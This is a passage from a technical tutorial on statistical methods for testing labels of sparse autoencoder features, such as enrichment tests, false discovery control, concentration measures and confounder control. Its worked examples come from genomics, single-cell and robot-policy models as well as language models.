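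Unlike lift, the odds ratio has no ceiling, which makes it the better choice for a very common property. Kalra, Paulin and Sedlazeck (2026), in *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering*, studied software that reports large insertions and deletions in a person's DNA, sometimes wrongly. They trained an autoencoder on Evo 2, the DNA model introduced in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), and looked for features that separate real variants from false ones. About 88 per cent of the reported variants were real, so no feature could have a lift above 1.14 for "real". Of 3,700 features, 812 had an odds ratio above 2, which Kalra and colleagues call a strong bias towards real variants, and 377 had one below 0.5, a strong bias towards false ones.

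When 88 per cent of variants are real, a feature that just meets the "strong" threshold with an odds ratio of 2 has a precision of about 94 per cent. At the other threshold, an odds ratio of 0.5, about 79 per cent of the variants a feature fires on are still real. The odds ratio also doesn't account for chance. The 3,700 features include any that fired at least six times, and a feature that fires on six variants picked at random will hit only real ones almost half the time, which gives it an infinite odds ratio. Some features are much clearer than the thresholds require. For one of them, 98.7 per cent of the deletions it fires on overlap an Alu element, a stretch of about 300 letters that recurs throughout the human genome.

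### Choices that change the answer

The lift of 6 in the medicines example depends on several decisions that often go unstated when a lift is published. The table shows how the lift changes when these decisions are varied one at a time, again with invented numbers.

| Change to the example | Expected overlap | Observed overlap | Lift | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 60 | 6 | 30% | 12% |
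| Background of medical text only | 100 | 60 | 0.6 | 30% | 12% |
| Documents counted, not windows | 1 | 6 | 6 | 30% | 12% |
| Higher firing threshold | 2 | 30 | 15 | 75% | 6% |
| Half of the annotations missing | 5 | 30 | 6 | 15% | 12% |

The choice of background matters most. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 windows come from medical articles and that these contain all the firings and all the medicines. If the researcher compares the firings only with other medical windows, the overlap expected by chance is 100, and the windows where the feature fires mention medicines less often than medical windows do in general. This result and the one against general text are both correct, and together they show that the feature has something to do with medicine but clearly isn't a feature for medicines. A researcher can therefore use a broad background to find a candidate label and then a narrow one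 to test it, because passages on the same topic, like near misses, make a harder test than random passages.

Fisher's test assumes that units are independent, but neighbouring tokens or windows are not. Suppose the 10,000 windows come from 1,000 documents of ten windows each, and that within a document either every window names a medicine or none does, and the feature fires on every window or on none. There are then only 1,000 independent observations, with the feature firing in 20 documents, medicines named in 50, and both occurring in 6. The lift is still 6, but the p-value rises from 3 × 10⁻³¹ to about 0.0003, which might not be significant after correcting for testing many properties. The mouse analysis has a similar problem. Consecutive tokens share video frames, an attack lasts several seconds and a clip contains 64 tokens, so the top hundred tokens could come from just two clips. The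 safest approach is to count the largest unit within which the data repeat, such as the document, the recording or the patient.

A higher firing threshold lowers recall and raises precision, as with the coffee feature, and usually raises the lift too. The figures in the table assume that 30 of the feature's 40 strongest firings are on medicines. Taking the top hundred tokens, as Su and colleagues did, is like setting a very high threshold, so the resulting lift describes only the feature's strongest firings.

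Incomplete annotations can also lead a researcher to reject a good label. If the annotator misses half of the medicines at random, the apparent precision falls by half. The lift is unchanged, because the observed and expected overlaps both fall by half. In practice, omissions are rarely random. Biological databases cover well-studied genes and species best, so a feature that fires on less-studied ones will seem to lack a property that nobody has checked them for.

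### Correcting for many tests

Testing an autoencoder's 4,608 features against a database of 1,000 terms (an invented figure) could take about 4.6 million tests. Even if no feature were related to any term, a threshold of p < 0.05 could yield about 230,000 false enrichments. The usual remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those the researcher accepts, using a method such as the Benjamini-Hochberg rule.

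1. Choose a rate q, such as 0.05.
2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m.
4. Accept the results with the k smallest p-values.

Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.024, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, and q = 0.05. The limits are then 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The largest p-value within its limit is 0.028, so the rule accepts that result and the two with smaller p-values, even though 0.024 is above its limit of 0.02. The stricter Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with q/m = 0.01 and would accept only the first.

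A test with no real association has a probability of at most t of producing a p-value at or below t. If the researcher runs m tests and accepts every result with a p-value up to t, chance will therefore produce at most about mt false results. If k results pass, the false share is at most about mt/k, and the rule keeps mt/k at or below q. The proof requires the tests to be independent or to have certain kinds of positive dependence.

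The rule corrects only for the number of tests. If the p-values are too small because the researcher treated neighbouring tokens as independent, they remain too small afterwards. A researcher who applies the rule to each feature separately also accepts a 5 per cent risk that a feature with no real association will receive at least one term. Of 4,608 such features, about 230 would be falsely labelled. Applying the rule once, to a single list of the tests for all features, avoids this.

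The model may not use a feature even if the feature passes the correction. Guo and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Hochberg rule within each task, and 39 features passed in the task with the prompt about Turkey. These included the top-ranked feature, even though ablating it barely changed the probability of "Turkish".

### The Geneformer and scGPT atlas

Biology has large databases of annotated genes, so enrichment tests are the obvious way to label the features of biological models. The most extensive example, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026), covers Geneformer and scGPT, two models each trained on the gene activity of some 30 million individual cells. Both process a cell roughly as a language model processes a text, with genes in place of words.

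Kendiukhov trained one TopK autoencoder for each layer of Geneformer and scGPT. Geneformer's 18 layers yielded 82,525 live features. For each feature, he took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and used a one-sided Fisher test to check for overlap with the gene sets in five databases of pathways, protein interactions and gene regulation. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 0.05, 43,241 of the Geneformer features (52.4 per cent) overlapped significantly with at least one gene set, compared with 7,595 of the 24,527 scGPT features (31.0 per cent).

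Some of these annotations are convincing. The strongest genes of one feature in Geneformer's first layer include MKI67, TOP2A and AURKB, which are all active in dividing cells, and four databases support the label "mitosis". But having "at least one significant term" is weak evidence for a name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pathway contains 100 of 20,000 genes and that 3 of a feature's top 20 belong to it. The expected number by chance is 0.1, so the lift is 30 and the p-value about 0.0001, although 17 of the 20 genes are outside the pathway. The result again depends heavily on the background. If only 2,000 genes are active in the cells under study, and 60 of them belong to the pathway, the same three genes give a lift of 5 and a p-value of about 0.02.

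The annotated Geneformer features also have nearly eight significant terms each on average (336,067 in all), so the test does not determine which term should become the label. A test for enrichment in cell types was even less selective. In layer 7 of scGPT, 2,028 of 2,048 features were enriched for at least one of 56 types, so a researcher learns very little about a feature from knowing that it passed.

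Despite all these annotations, Kendiukhov found that the features did not capture which genes control which. Transcription factors are proteins that switch other genes on or off, and one of the five databases lists their known targets. Layer 11 of Geneformer has 112 significant matches between a feature and the target set of some factor, so a label such as "targets of factor X" could pass the enrichment test. To check whether the features track regulation, Kendiukhov used data from cells in which experimenters had suppressed one gene at a time. Suppressing a gene significantly changed at least one feature's activation in 92 of 100 cases. But the responding features matched the factor's known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors among those genes. At a 5 per cent threshold, chance alone could produce two or three such matches.

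The problem might have been that the autoencoder had seen only one type of cell, a leukaemia line. When Kendiukhov trained new ones on a mixture of tissues, the count rose to 5 of 48, but none of the original three factors was among them, so the increase looks more like noise than improvement. Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer itself, which has learned which genes tend to be active together but hardly anything about which genes activate others. The experiment is good evidence against labels that mention regulation, but weaker evidence that the model has learned nothing about it. The database lists only a fraction of the true targets, and an average of 2.5 features responded to each suppressed gene, which leaves few genes to compare with the list.

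Ablation gave a more favourable result for ordinary pathway labels. Kendiukhov set 50 richly annotated features in layer 11 of Geneformer to zero, one at a time, and compared how much the output changed at genes matching the feature's annotation with how much it changed at other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, and the ratio exceeded 2 for 30 of the 50 features. The same experiment on scGPT gave a median of 0.98, which means no specificity, but it was a poor test because Kendiukhov had to replace the real expression values with a constant.

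### Selecting features with knockoffs

Enrichment tests examine one feature at a time, so correlated features can all pass when only one of them matters. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used a method that compares features with each other while controlling the false discovery rate. Enkhbayar applied it to 4,096 sentences from film reviews, looking for features related to sentiment among the 512 most active of the 32,768 features in an autoencoder for the small language model Pythia-70M.

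The method gives each feature a knockoff, a synthetic variable with the same correlations to the other features but no information about sentiment beyond what the real features already provide. Enkhbayar then trained a classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 variables at once, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. Each feature's score W is the size of its own weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. A feature that adds nothing is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method selects all features with a score of at least t, where t is the smallest value for which

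(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ q

With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. At most 11 features therefore had scores of −0.158 or below, since (1 + 11)/129 is just under 0.1.

The procedure guarantees that the share of false discoveries will be at most 10 per cent on average over many repetitions. The share in any one selection can be higher, so Enkhbayar goes too far in suggesting that researchers may report that at most 10 per cent of the 129 discoveries are false. The guarantee also requires knockoffs that match the joint distribution of the features. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian (bell-curve) approximation, but real activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. For example, one of the ten highest-scoring features is active on only 5 per cent of the sentences. The 10 per cent figure is therefore approximate, and it is hard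 to know how far off it is.

This method counts a feature as a discovery if it helps to predict sentiment when all the other features are known. That is a stricter condition than enrichment, so the 383 rejected features may not all be noise or spurious correlations, as Enkhbayar describes them. If two features carried the same information about sentiment, neither would add anything to the other, and the method could reject both. Other rejected features may carry a real signal too weak to detect in 4,096 sentences.

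Selecting a feature also does not determine how to label it. The top-scoring feature fires on 74 per cent of the sentences, and firing this often limits the label's precision, as it did for the climate-change label. If half of the reviews were positive, the precision of "positive sentiment" could not exceed about 67 per cent, however certain the association. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the method does not establish what a feature represents or whether it has a causal role.

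### The prophage feature in Evo 2

An association that is real in one dataset can also be unreliable in others. Evo 2's developers examined the model with an autoencoder on layer 26, described in *Interpreting Evo 2* by the interpretability company Goodfire, and found a feature, f/19746, associated with prophages across many kinds of bacteria. A prophage is viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. If the label holds, the feature is a prophage detector that nobody had to train for that purpose.

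Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it fired cleanly on the prophages. In others it gave a noisy signal throughout, or fired sparsely in places unrelated to any prophage. They then rescaled the signal within each genome, smoothed it and merged neighbouring regions. They scored the result with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four cells of the two-by-two table into a number between −1 and 1, with 0 for guessing. The feature averaged 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's full activity and about 0.79 for the best conventional tool. The invented example of a medicines feature, with its lift of 6, would score 0.16.

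That is a respectable result for a single feature, and the true performance may be somewhat better because the reference annotations are incomplete. The models in the study flagged 305 regions outside any annotated prophage, with at least two models flagging each region. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed these regions manually and judged 22 to be likely viruses that the annotations had missed and another 92 to be possible ones. Most of the rest showed only weak signs of a virus or were other kinds of mobile DNA, which resemble prophages in composition and structure. A firing outside the annotated regions may therefore be a correct detection, a response to similar mobile DNA, or noise, but the two-by-two table counts all three as errors.

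However, missing annotations cannot explain why the feature is clean in one genome and noisy in another. Pooling all 80 genomes into one table would hide this difference and could still give a high lift, so each genome needs its own table. Anyone who wants to use the feature on a new species should first check it against a few known prophages in that species.

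## Measuring how concentrated a feature's activity is

A table that pools many genomes, documents or recordings also doesn't show how much each one contributes. If a feature fires 500 times on text about chemistry, but 450 of those firings come from one article, the evidence for the label "chemistry" is much weaker than the count suggests. Measures of concentration show whether a feature's activation comes from many independent sources or only a few. A source can be a document, a token, a position in the text, a robot's attempt at a task, or a class such as a subject or a cell type.

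### Largest share and effective number

To measure concentration, add up the feature's activations within each source and divide each sum by the total. This gives every source s a share pₛ. The simplest measure is the largest share. The entropy uses all of them:

H = −Σₛ pₛ ln pₛ

The entropy H is 0 when all of a feature's activation comes from one source, and ln n when n sources contribute equally. The effective number of sources, exp(H), is the number of equally contributing sources that would have the same entropy.

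In an invented example, a feature fires in ten documents, one of which supplies 91 per cent of the activation while the other nine supply 1 per cent each. The entropy of these shares is H = −0.91 ln 0.91 − 9 × 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.50, so the effective number of documents is exp(0.50) ≈ 1.65. If the shares were equal, H would be ln 10 and the effective number would be 10.

It is worth reporting both the largest share and the effective number of sources, exp(H). Suppose one document supplies half of the activation. The effective number is 2 if a second document supplies the other half, but about 14 if 50 documents supply 1 per cent each. The largest share is 50 per cent in both cases. An alternative to exp(H) is 1/Σpₛ², which gives more weight to the largest sources.

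Both measures are hard to interpret without a baseline. If one document contained 91 per cent of the corpus, a feature that fired at random would also have about 1.65 effective documents, so the researcher should calculate the same number for the corpus itself. Rare features need extra care because a feature that fires five times can't have more than five effective documents, whatever it responds to.

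### One number, several meanings

A figure of 1.65 can support a label or undermine it, depending on what the ten sources are.

| Where 91 per cent of the activation falls (invented) | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| One subject of ten | The subject is a candidate for the label |
| One document of ten | The feature may respond to anything peculiar to that document |
| One token of ten | The feature may follow a spelling, like the "coff" feature |
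| One position of ten | The feature may respond to a marker at the start of the text |

A feature whose activity is concentrated in one document is hard to label because the document's subject, style, layout and repeated phrases occur together. They all fit the firing examples equally well, and reading more of those examples won't show which one the feature responds to. A label such as "chemistry" is therefore best supported when the activity is concentrated on chemistry but spread across many chemistry documents. As with lift, a class's share of the activity is evidence of concentration only if it exceeds the class's share of the data.

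### Memorized and general features in robot policies

Robot data come in episodes, each a recording of one attempt at a task, which makes concentration easy to measure. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They examined two versions of the model π0.5, one trained further on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 tasks, and the other on DROID, a collection of recordings from real robots. The DROID sample had 2,000 episodes with 1,545 different instructions.

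They call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, across many episodes. A memorized feature responds to one episode, one scene or a narrow variant of a task. Four measures separate the two:

- Episode coverage is the share of episodes in which the feature fires at least once.
- Onset count is the average number of times the feature switches on in an episode where it fires. It switches on above 0.1 and off at zero, so small fluctuations don't count.
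- Peak activation is the average of the feature's highest activations in those episodes.
- Run length is the average length of an unbroken stretch of activity, as a fraction of the episode.

Swann and colleagues labelled 15 general and 15 memorized features by hand for each dataset and fitted a classifier to them. For LIBERO, a feature counts as general if this score is positive:

−4.20 + 1.89 × onsets + 1.80 × coverage + 0.52 × peak − 0.36 × run length

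The classifier matched all 30 hand labels when tested on each feature in turn, but the test was easy because the team had left out every ambiguous feature. In layer 5, it classed 2,012 of 2,044 features (98.4 per cent) as memorized in the LIBERO model and 1,942 of 2,046 (94.9 per cent) in the DROID model. Across the four layers the team examined, the shares were 97.4 per cent for LIBERO and 89.2 per cent for DROID. In OpenVLA, an older model, the share was 99.6 per cent.

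A memorized feature can still be interpretable. Of 20 randomly chosen features from layer 5 of the LIBERO model, 18 responded to something the researchers could identify. One DROID feature fires most strongly when the robot grasps chess pieces in a particular office. It also fires more weakly on chess boards elsewhere, so neither "office" nor "chess" is quite the right label.

Swann and colleagues describe two of the classifier's mistakes. In one, a LIBERO feature fires in 73 per cent of episodes, always within the first 20 timesteps and regardless of the scene, which suggests that it represents the robot's starting pose. Because it switches on only once per episode, it scores −1.02 and counts as memorized. Under the same formula, even a feature that fired once in every episode would count as memorized unless its average peak reached about 1, and this feature's average peak is 0.037. The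 LIBERO classifier therefore largely measures whether an event repeats within an episode.

The other mistake concerns a DROID feature that fires when the robot grasps a metal, glass, paper or plastic lid. It fires in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions mention a lid, and in 336 others, including some in which the robot has to open a pot. Its coverage is only 22.6 per cent because most DROID episodes involve no lids. A fairer measure would be coverage among the episodes in which the property occurs (here 116 of 135, or 86 per cent), together with the number of different scenes.

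### Does averaging the tokens create memorized features?

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) argue that Swann and colleagues' finding that most features are memorized depends on how they trained and labelled those features. At each timestep, π0.5 processes hundreds of image tokens as well as the instruction. Swann's team averaged all of these into one vector before training the autoencoder. They considered the timestep the natural unit of robot behaviour, and storing every token for one layer would have taken about 3.5 terabytes.

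Ahmed and colleagues instead trained on each token separately and tested every name on new episodes, with a limit on how many firings could come from any one episode. In the three OpenVLA autoencoders, between 15 and 31 features kept a name for a coming movement when objects started in new arrangements, and between 13 and 28 kept a name for the current state of the robot or an object. So some features do generalise. But each autoencoder has 16,384 features, and 59 of them, the sum of the two upper figures, would be 0.4 per cent, about the same share that Swann and colleagues classed as general in OpenVLA. The two shares measure different things, since Ahmed's method can't name a general feature whose meaning is missing from a fixed list. Still, the result doesn't refute the claim that most features are memorized.

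To settle the question, someone would have to train both kinds of autoencoder on the same episodes and classify the features in the same way. The existing evidence is indirect:

- Swann and colleagues tried a finer division, with one vector per camera and one per text token, and found signs of generality in fewer than ten features per layer. This still averaged the 256 patches of each image.
- Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, replaced π0.5's activity with the output of an autoencoder trained on averaged action tokens. The robot's success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent, although the autoencoder reproduced more than 95 per cent of the variation in its training data. Averaging therefore discards something that π0.5 needs, but another model, SmolVLA, did equally well either way. The experiment did not test whether averaging produces memorized features.
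- Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, applied the same four measures and three new ones to seven policies, using one vector per timestep for each type of activity. The memorized share ranged from 2.0 to 99.4 per cent, and for π0.5 it was 64.1 per cent in visual activity and 44.4 per cent in action activity. Such a wide range suggests that more than averaging is involved. The lowest share comes from an autoencoder with 94 per cent dead features and the highest from one with 1 per cent, though another with few dead features had a memorized share of only 5 per cent.

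The memorized share therefore depends as much on the method as on the robot policy. Swann and colleagues recommend comparing shares between datasets instead, but they fitted a separate classifier to each dataset. A feature that fired once, briefly and weakly, in every episode would count as general under the DROID formula and memorized under the LIBERO one. Some of the difference between the two models could therefore come from the classifiers.

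### Dense features with a meaning

Dense features, which fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens, are at the opposite extreme from memorized features. Sun and colleagues found a role for many of them in Gemma 2 2B, so low concentration doesn't necessarily mean that a feature has no particular meaning.

Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder weights and decoder directions. An activation can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Most features that fire on more than 30 per cent of tokens have such a partner. It makes sense to interpret the pair together, since a label for one should usually imply a label for the other.

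Sun and colleagues divide dense features into six classes. One class, position features, tracks the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. To find these features, they measured the model's activity along each feature's direction in 5,000 passages, calculated its rank correlation with these distances, and selected features with a correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4. They used line breaks to locate paragraphs, but inserting artificial line breaks did not affect the paragraph features, which suggests that these features track real paragraphs.

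Context-binding features, found mainly in the middle layers, fire on long stretches of text about one idea, which differs between texts. One such feature seems to follow casino facts in one text and healthcare in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one feature of a pair, then asked a language model which feature's examples the resulting text resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the judge was undecided in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. The features may therefore mark whatever topic is current. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that they represent some fixed property too abstract to recognise, but labelling them with a single topic would be wrong in either case.

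Nullspace features lie largely along directions that have almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. In layer 25 they make up about 0.4 per cent of all features but 40 per cent of the dense ones. Ablating some of them changes the entropy of the model's predictions, which is how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Holding fixed the step that rescales the model's activity shrinks this effect, so these features seem to work through that step. Other nullspace features have little effect on entropy, and their role is unknown.

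Alphabet features raise or lower the probability of tokens with a particular first letter. One fires on 16 per cent of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens whose probability it affects most begin with R. Its meaning comes from its effect on the output, so someone who read only the passages on which it fires could easily miss it.

The remaining two classes are meaningful-word features, which follow parts of speech, and PCA features, which lie almost entirely along the directions in which the model's activity varies most. Massive activations can also create a dominant direction, so a PCA feature may reflect those activations and have no meaning of its own.

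### Nonlocality as a measure of abstraction

The same entropy formula can measure how much of a text a feature depends on. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) starts from a token on which the feature fires and calculates how much a small change to each token up to that point would alter the activation. Each of these sensitivities is squared and divided by the sum of the squares to give that token's share. The feature's nonlocality is the entropy of the shares, averaged over its 32 strongest firings.

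Lin and colleagues measure entropy in bits over 128 tokens at a time, so the maximum is 7 bits, reached when all 128 matter equally. In an invented example where 90 per cent of the influence comes from the firing token and 1 per cent from each of ten others, the nonlocality is 0.8 bits. The idea is that a feature for a topic or a line of reasoning depends on a longer passage than a feature for a word or spelling, which depends on only a token or two.

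Nonlocality is fairly stable across different kinds of text. Lin and colleagues ranked 2,000 features of Gemma-2-2B by nonlocality on Wikipedia articles, maths problems and Python code. The rank correlations were 0.71 to 0.92, with the lowest in the deepest layer tested. In pairs of one feature that depends on context and one that depends on particular tokens, the contextual feature had the higher nonlocality 73 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

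Features with high nonlocality were also less likely to fire falsely when the researchers inserted related words into a text (a correlation of −0.46). Nonlocality had a correlation of +0.27 with the score for failures to fire on paraphrases. If a higher score means more failures, as its description suggests, one would expect a negative correlation, because an abstract feature should still fire when the wording changes. A feature can also depend on many tokens without being abstract, as a feature that measured average word length would.

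Low nonlocality is more useful, as a reason to doubt an ambitious label. Lin and colleagues examined features that other researchers had selected for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that hide a harmful request in other text. Most of the effective features had low nonlocality and responded to position in the prompt, so a label such as "harmful intent" would still have been wrong.

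## Separating a property from what comes with it

A feature that responds to position in a prompt can look like a feature for harmful intent if the harmful prompts in the data share a layout. Measuring enrichment can't reveal the mistake, because both properties occur where the feature fires. To separate them, a researcher needs to measure a conditional effect, which is the change in the feature's activation, or in how often it fires, when one property changes and other specified properties stay fixed.

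In an invented example, a corpus has 10,000 windows of text, 1,000 of them legal. A feature fires on 90 per cent of the windows that contain the word "shall" and on 1 per cent of all others.

| Invented counts | Windows | Feature fires | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, with "shall" | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| Legal, without "shall" | 600 | 6 | 1% |
| Other, with "shall" | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Other, without "shall" | 8,900 | 89 | 1% |

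The feature fires on 366 of the 1,000 legal windows (36.6 per cent) and on 179 of the 9,000 others (2.0 per cent). "Legal text" has a lift of 6.7 and would pass an enrichment test. But among windows that are alike in whether they contain "shall", legal text has no effect on how often the feature fires, while "shall" raises the firing rate by 89 percentage points in both legal and other text. The word is a confounder because it is more common in legal text and makes the feature fire, which creates the association between legal text and the feature. As a label, "the word 'shall'" has a precision of 83 per cent and a recall of 90 per cent, compared with 67 and 37 per cent for "legal text".

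### Stratified tables and regression

The table above is stratified, meaning it divides the data by the suspected confounder and makes comparisons within each group. This is the easiest method but also the weakest, because it controls only for the property used to divide the data. Legal windows may also have longer sentences or more numbered clauses. Dividing by ten yes-or-no properties at once would create 1,024 groups, averaging fewer than ten windows each.

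Regression can hold more properties fixed, at the price of assuming a simple form for their effects. In the example, with each property equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent, it gives

firing rate = 0.01 + 0 × legal + 0.89 × shall

Without the last term, the coefficient of "legal" would be 0.346. The formula assumes that "shall" has the same effect in both kinds of text. Adding a product term, legal × shall, would allow the effects to differ.

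The product term is essential when an effect changes direction. Suppose a feature fires on 80 per cent of formal windows and 20 per cent of informal ones in English, and the rates are reversed in German. With equal numbers of each kind of window, formality has no effect overall, and a regression that adjusts for language but omits the product of formality and language also gives an effect of zero.

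*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) builds both ideas into the search for features that distinguish two groups of texts. In one example, language about national parks predicts a US politician's party because public land is unevenly distributed among the states, not because parks are inherently partisan. The paper's first method takes each activation and each group label and subtracts the average for texts of the same kind, such as those on the same topic. It also gives rare kinds more weight. The second method adds product terms.

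They tested the methods on summaries of congressional bills in which they had planted known differences. When the relevant topics were rarest in one of the groups, the first method's hypotheses matched the planted differences with a score of 0.73 out of 1, compared with 0.39 for ordinary regression and 0.36 for product terms. When the differences reversed between two periods, only product terms recovered them. A researcher therefore has to consider beforehand whether an effect might reverse.

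For a quantity such as age, one can use a partial correlation, which removes from two variables whatever a third one predicts and then correlates the remainders. Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *GeoSAE*, did this for features of a model trained on brain scans. Both the brain's appearance and the risk of Alzheimer's disease change with age, so without a correction nearly every feature seems related to the disease. If a feature has a correlation of r with the diagnosis and s with age, and the diagnosis has a correlation of t with age, the partial correlation is

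(r − st) / √((1 − s²)(1 − t²))

If s is 0.6 and t is 0.5, age alone would produce a correlation of 0.3 between the feature and the diagnosis. The partial correlation is then zero if r is 0.3, and 0.22 if r is 0.45. Nerrise and colleagues named each feature after the variable with the strongest significant partial correlation, and used "aging" if only the correlation with age was significant. Because this step controls only for age, they also checked the features against other records, including scanner details.

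### Holding the wrong property fixed

It makes sense to hold age fixed in this case, but not the size of the hippocampus. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus, and the shrinkage is part of how the disease appears on a brain scan. Comparing only people with hippocampi of the same size could make a feature that responds to the disease look unrelated to it.

Filtering can also mislead. Suppose the researcher with the "shall" feature first discards all text that isn't formal, using a filter that keeps any window that is legal or contains "shall". All 1,000 legal windows remain, and the feature fires on 36.6 per cent of them. The only other windows left are the 100 with "shall", and the feature fires on 90 per cent of those. Legal text now seems to suppress the feature. The filter created this association by selecting on something that depends on both whether a window is legal and whether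 it contains "shall".

Controlling for the right property still gives a wrong answer if the annotations are poor. If an annotator misses half of the occurrences of "shall" at random, the group labelled as lacking the word will contain 800 legal windows. The feature fires on 186 (23 per cent) of these, but on only 1.5 per cent of the non-legal windows in the group. A researcher who trusted the annotations would wrongly conclude that legal text matters even without "shall".

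### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ only in the property under test. "The tenant shall pay the rent" and "The tenant must pay the rent" are both legal, so if the feature fires only on the first, legal meaning alone is not enough to activate it. The pair also keeps constant the properties that nobody thought to record, which no table or regression can do. It is best to try several replacements for "shall", since "must" is also less old-fashioned, and to add non-legal pairs, such as "We shall have tea" and "We will have tea".

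*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) used pairs of this kind to study grammatical number. The phrases come in sets of four that keep the same two nouns and the word "near" but vary whether each noun is singular or plural, such as "the key near the cabinet", "the keys near the cabinet", "the key near the cabinets" and "the keys near the cabinets". If a feature had activations of 0.2, 3.1, 0.3 and 3.0 on these (invented numbers), making the first noun plural would add 2.9 or 2.7, while making the second plural would change almost nothing. The feature's activation would then depend on whether the subject is singular or plural, so "plural nouns" would be too broad a label.

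The study built 128 pairs from 64 combinations of nouns and used different words for validation, which guards against a result that holds only for particular nouns. In one validation, 58 of 128 pairs met the conditions for inclusion. Conclusions from such a test apply only to the included pairs, which may be easier than the rest.

### Inserting a cue and paraphrasing it away

Minimal pairs work well for a word or an ending, but it is hard to write two sentences that differ only in whether they contain reasoning. For a property like reasoning, a researcher can test the suspected cue in real text.

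Insertion adds the cue to text that lacks the property and leaves the rest unchanged. If adding "shall" to a recipe makes the feature fire, the word is enough to activate it, and the label "legal text" is doubtful. Paraphrase removes the cue but keeps the meaning. If the feature no longer fires on a contract rewritten in plain English, legal meaning alone is not enough to activate it. A thorough paraphrase is the more demanding test because it also removes cues that the researcher has not identified, but it changes so many words at once that the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

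New texts with a similar meaning don't always separate a property from the cues that come with it. Tian and colleagues generated texts that resembled a feature's own examples, and such texts may well contain the same cue. A feature for the word "shall" could fire on ten out of ten new contract clauses, so this test could not distinguish it from a feature for contract language. Paraphrasing can also mislead in TopK autoencoders, because a change of wording can push a feature's score just below the cutoff even though the label is right.

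### Testing "reasoning" features

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and several research groups have looked for features that represent it. They usually compare activations on reasoning text and ordinary text. Reasoning text is full of words such as "wait" and "therefore", however, so a feature for one of these words would also pass. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, proposed three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

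1. Specificity: it fires reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
2. No spurious correlation: it does not fire on other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning.
3. Invariance: it remains stable when a paraphrase changes the vocabulary and style but preserves the reasoning.

To find candidate features, the study took 1,000 texts from a reasoning corpus and 1,000 from a general one, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. It ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between the two corpora's average values divided by the pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100. It did this separately for two reasoning corpora, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions. In the six Gemma-3 layers compared, the two lists shared only 11 to 32 features. This small overlap is a bad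 sign, because a feature for reasoning in general should be on both lists.

Ma and colleagues then inserted a few of each candidate feature's most activating tokens into ordinary text. In four of the eight versions of the test, they inserted three separate tokens, for instance at the start, spread through the text or in place of other words. In the other four, they inserted phrases of two or three tokens. They compared 500 texts with and without the insertion, and classified each feature by the version with the largest effect. The last column of the table pools results from their 14 main combinations of model, layer and corpus.

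| Class | Cohen's d after insertion | Significance | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | p < 0.01 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | p < 0.01 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | p < 0.05 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | p ≥ 0.05 if not significant | 26% |

The share in the first three classes ranged from 45 to 90 per cent in these 14 configurations. Across all 22 configurations in the study, which include three more models and two other ways of ranking features, the range was 43 to 96 per cent. These figures include weak effects. In the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, 43 per cent of the candidates from the general questions responded to insertion, but only 1 per cent were fully token-driven.

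A few tokens can be enough to activate a feature even if its natural activity is spread over many. In layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B, only 32 per cent of the candidate mathematics features drew more than half of their activation from 30 tokens, yet 90 per cent responded to inserted tokens. Measuring how concentrated a feature's activation is therefore cannot replace the insertion test.

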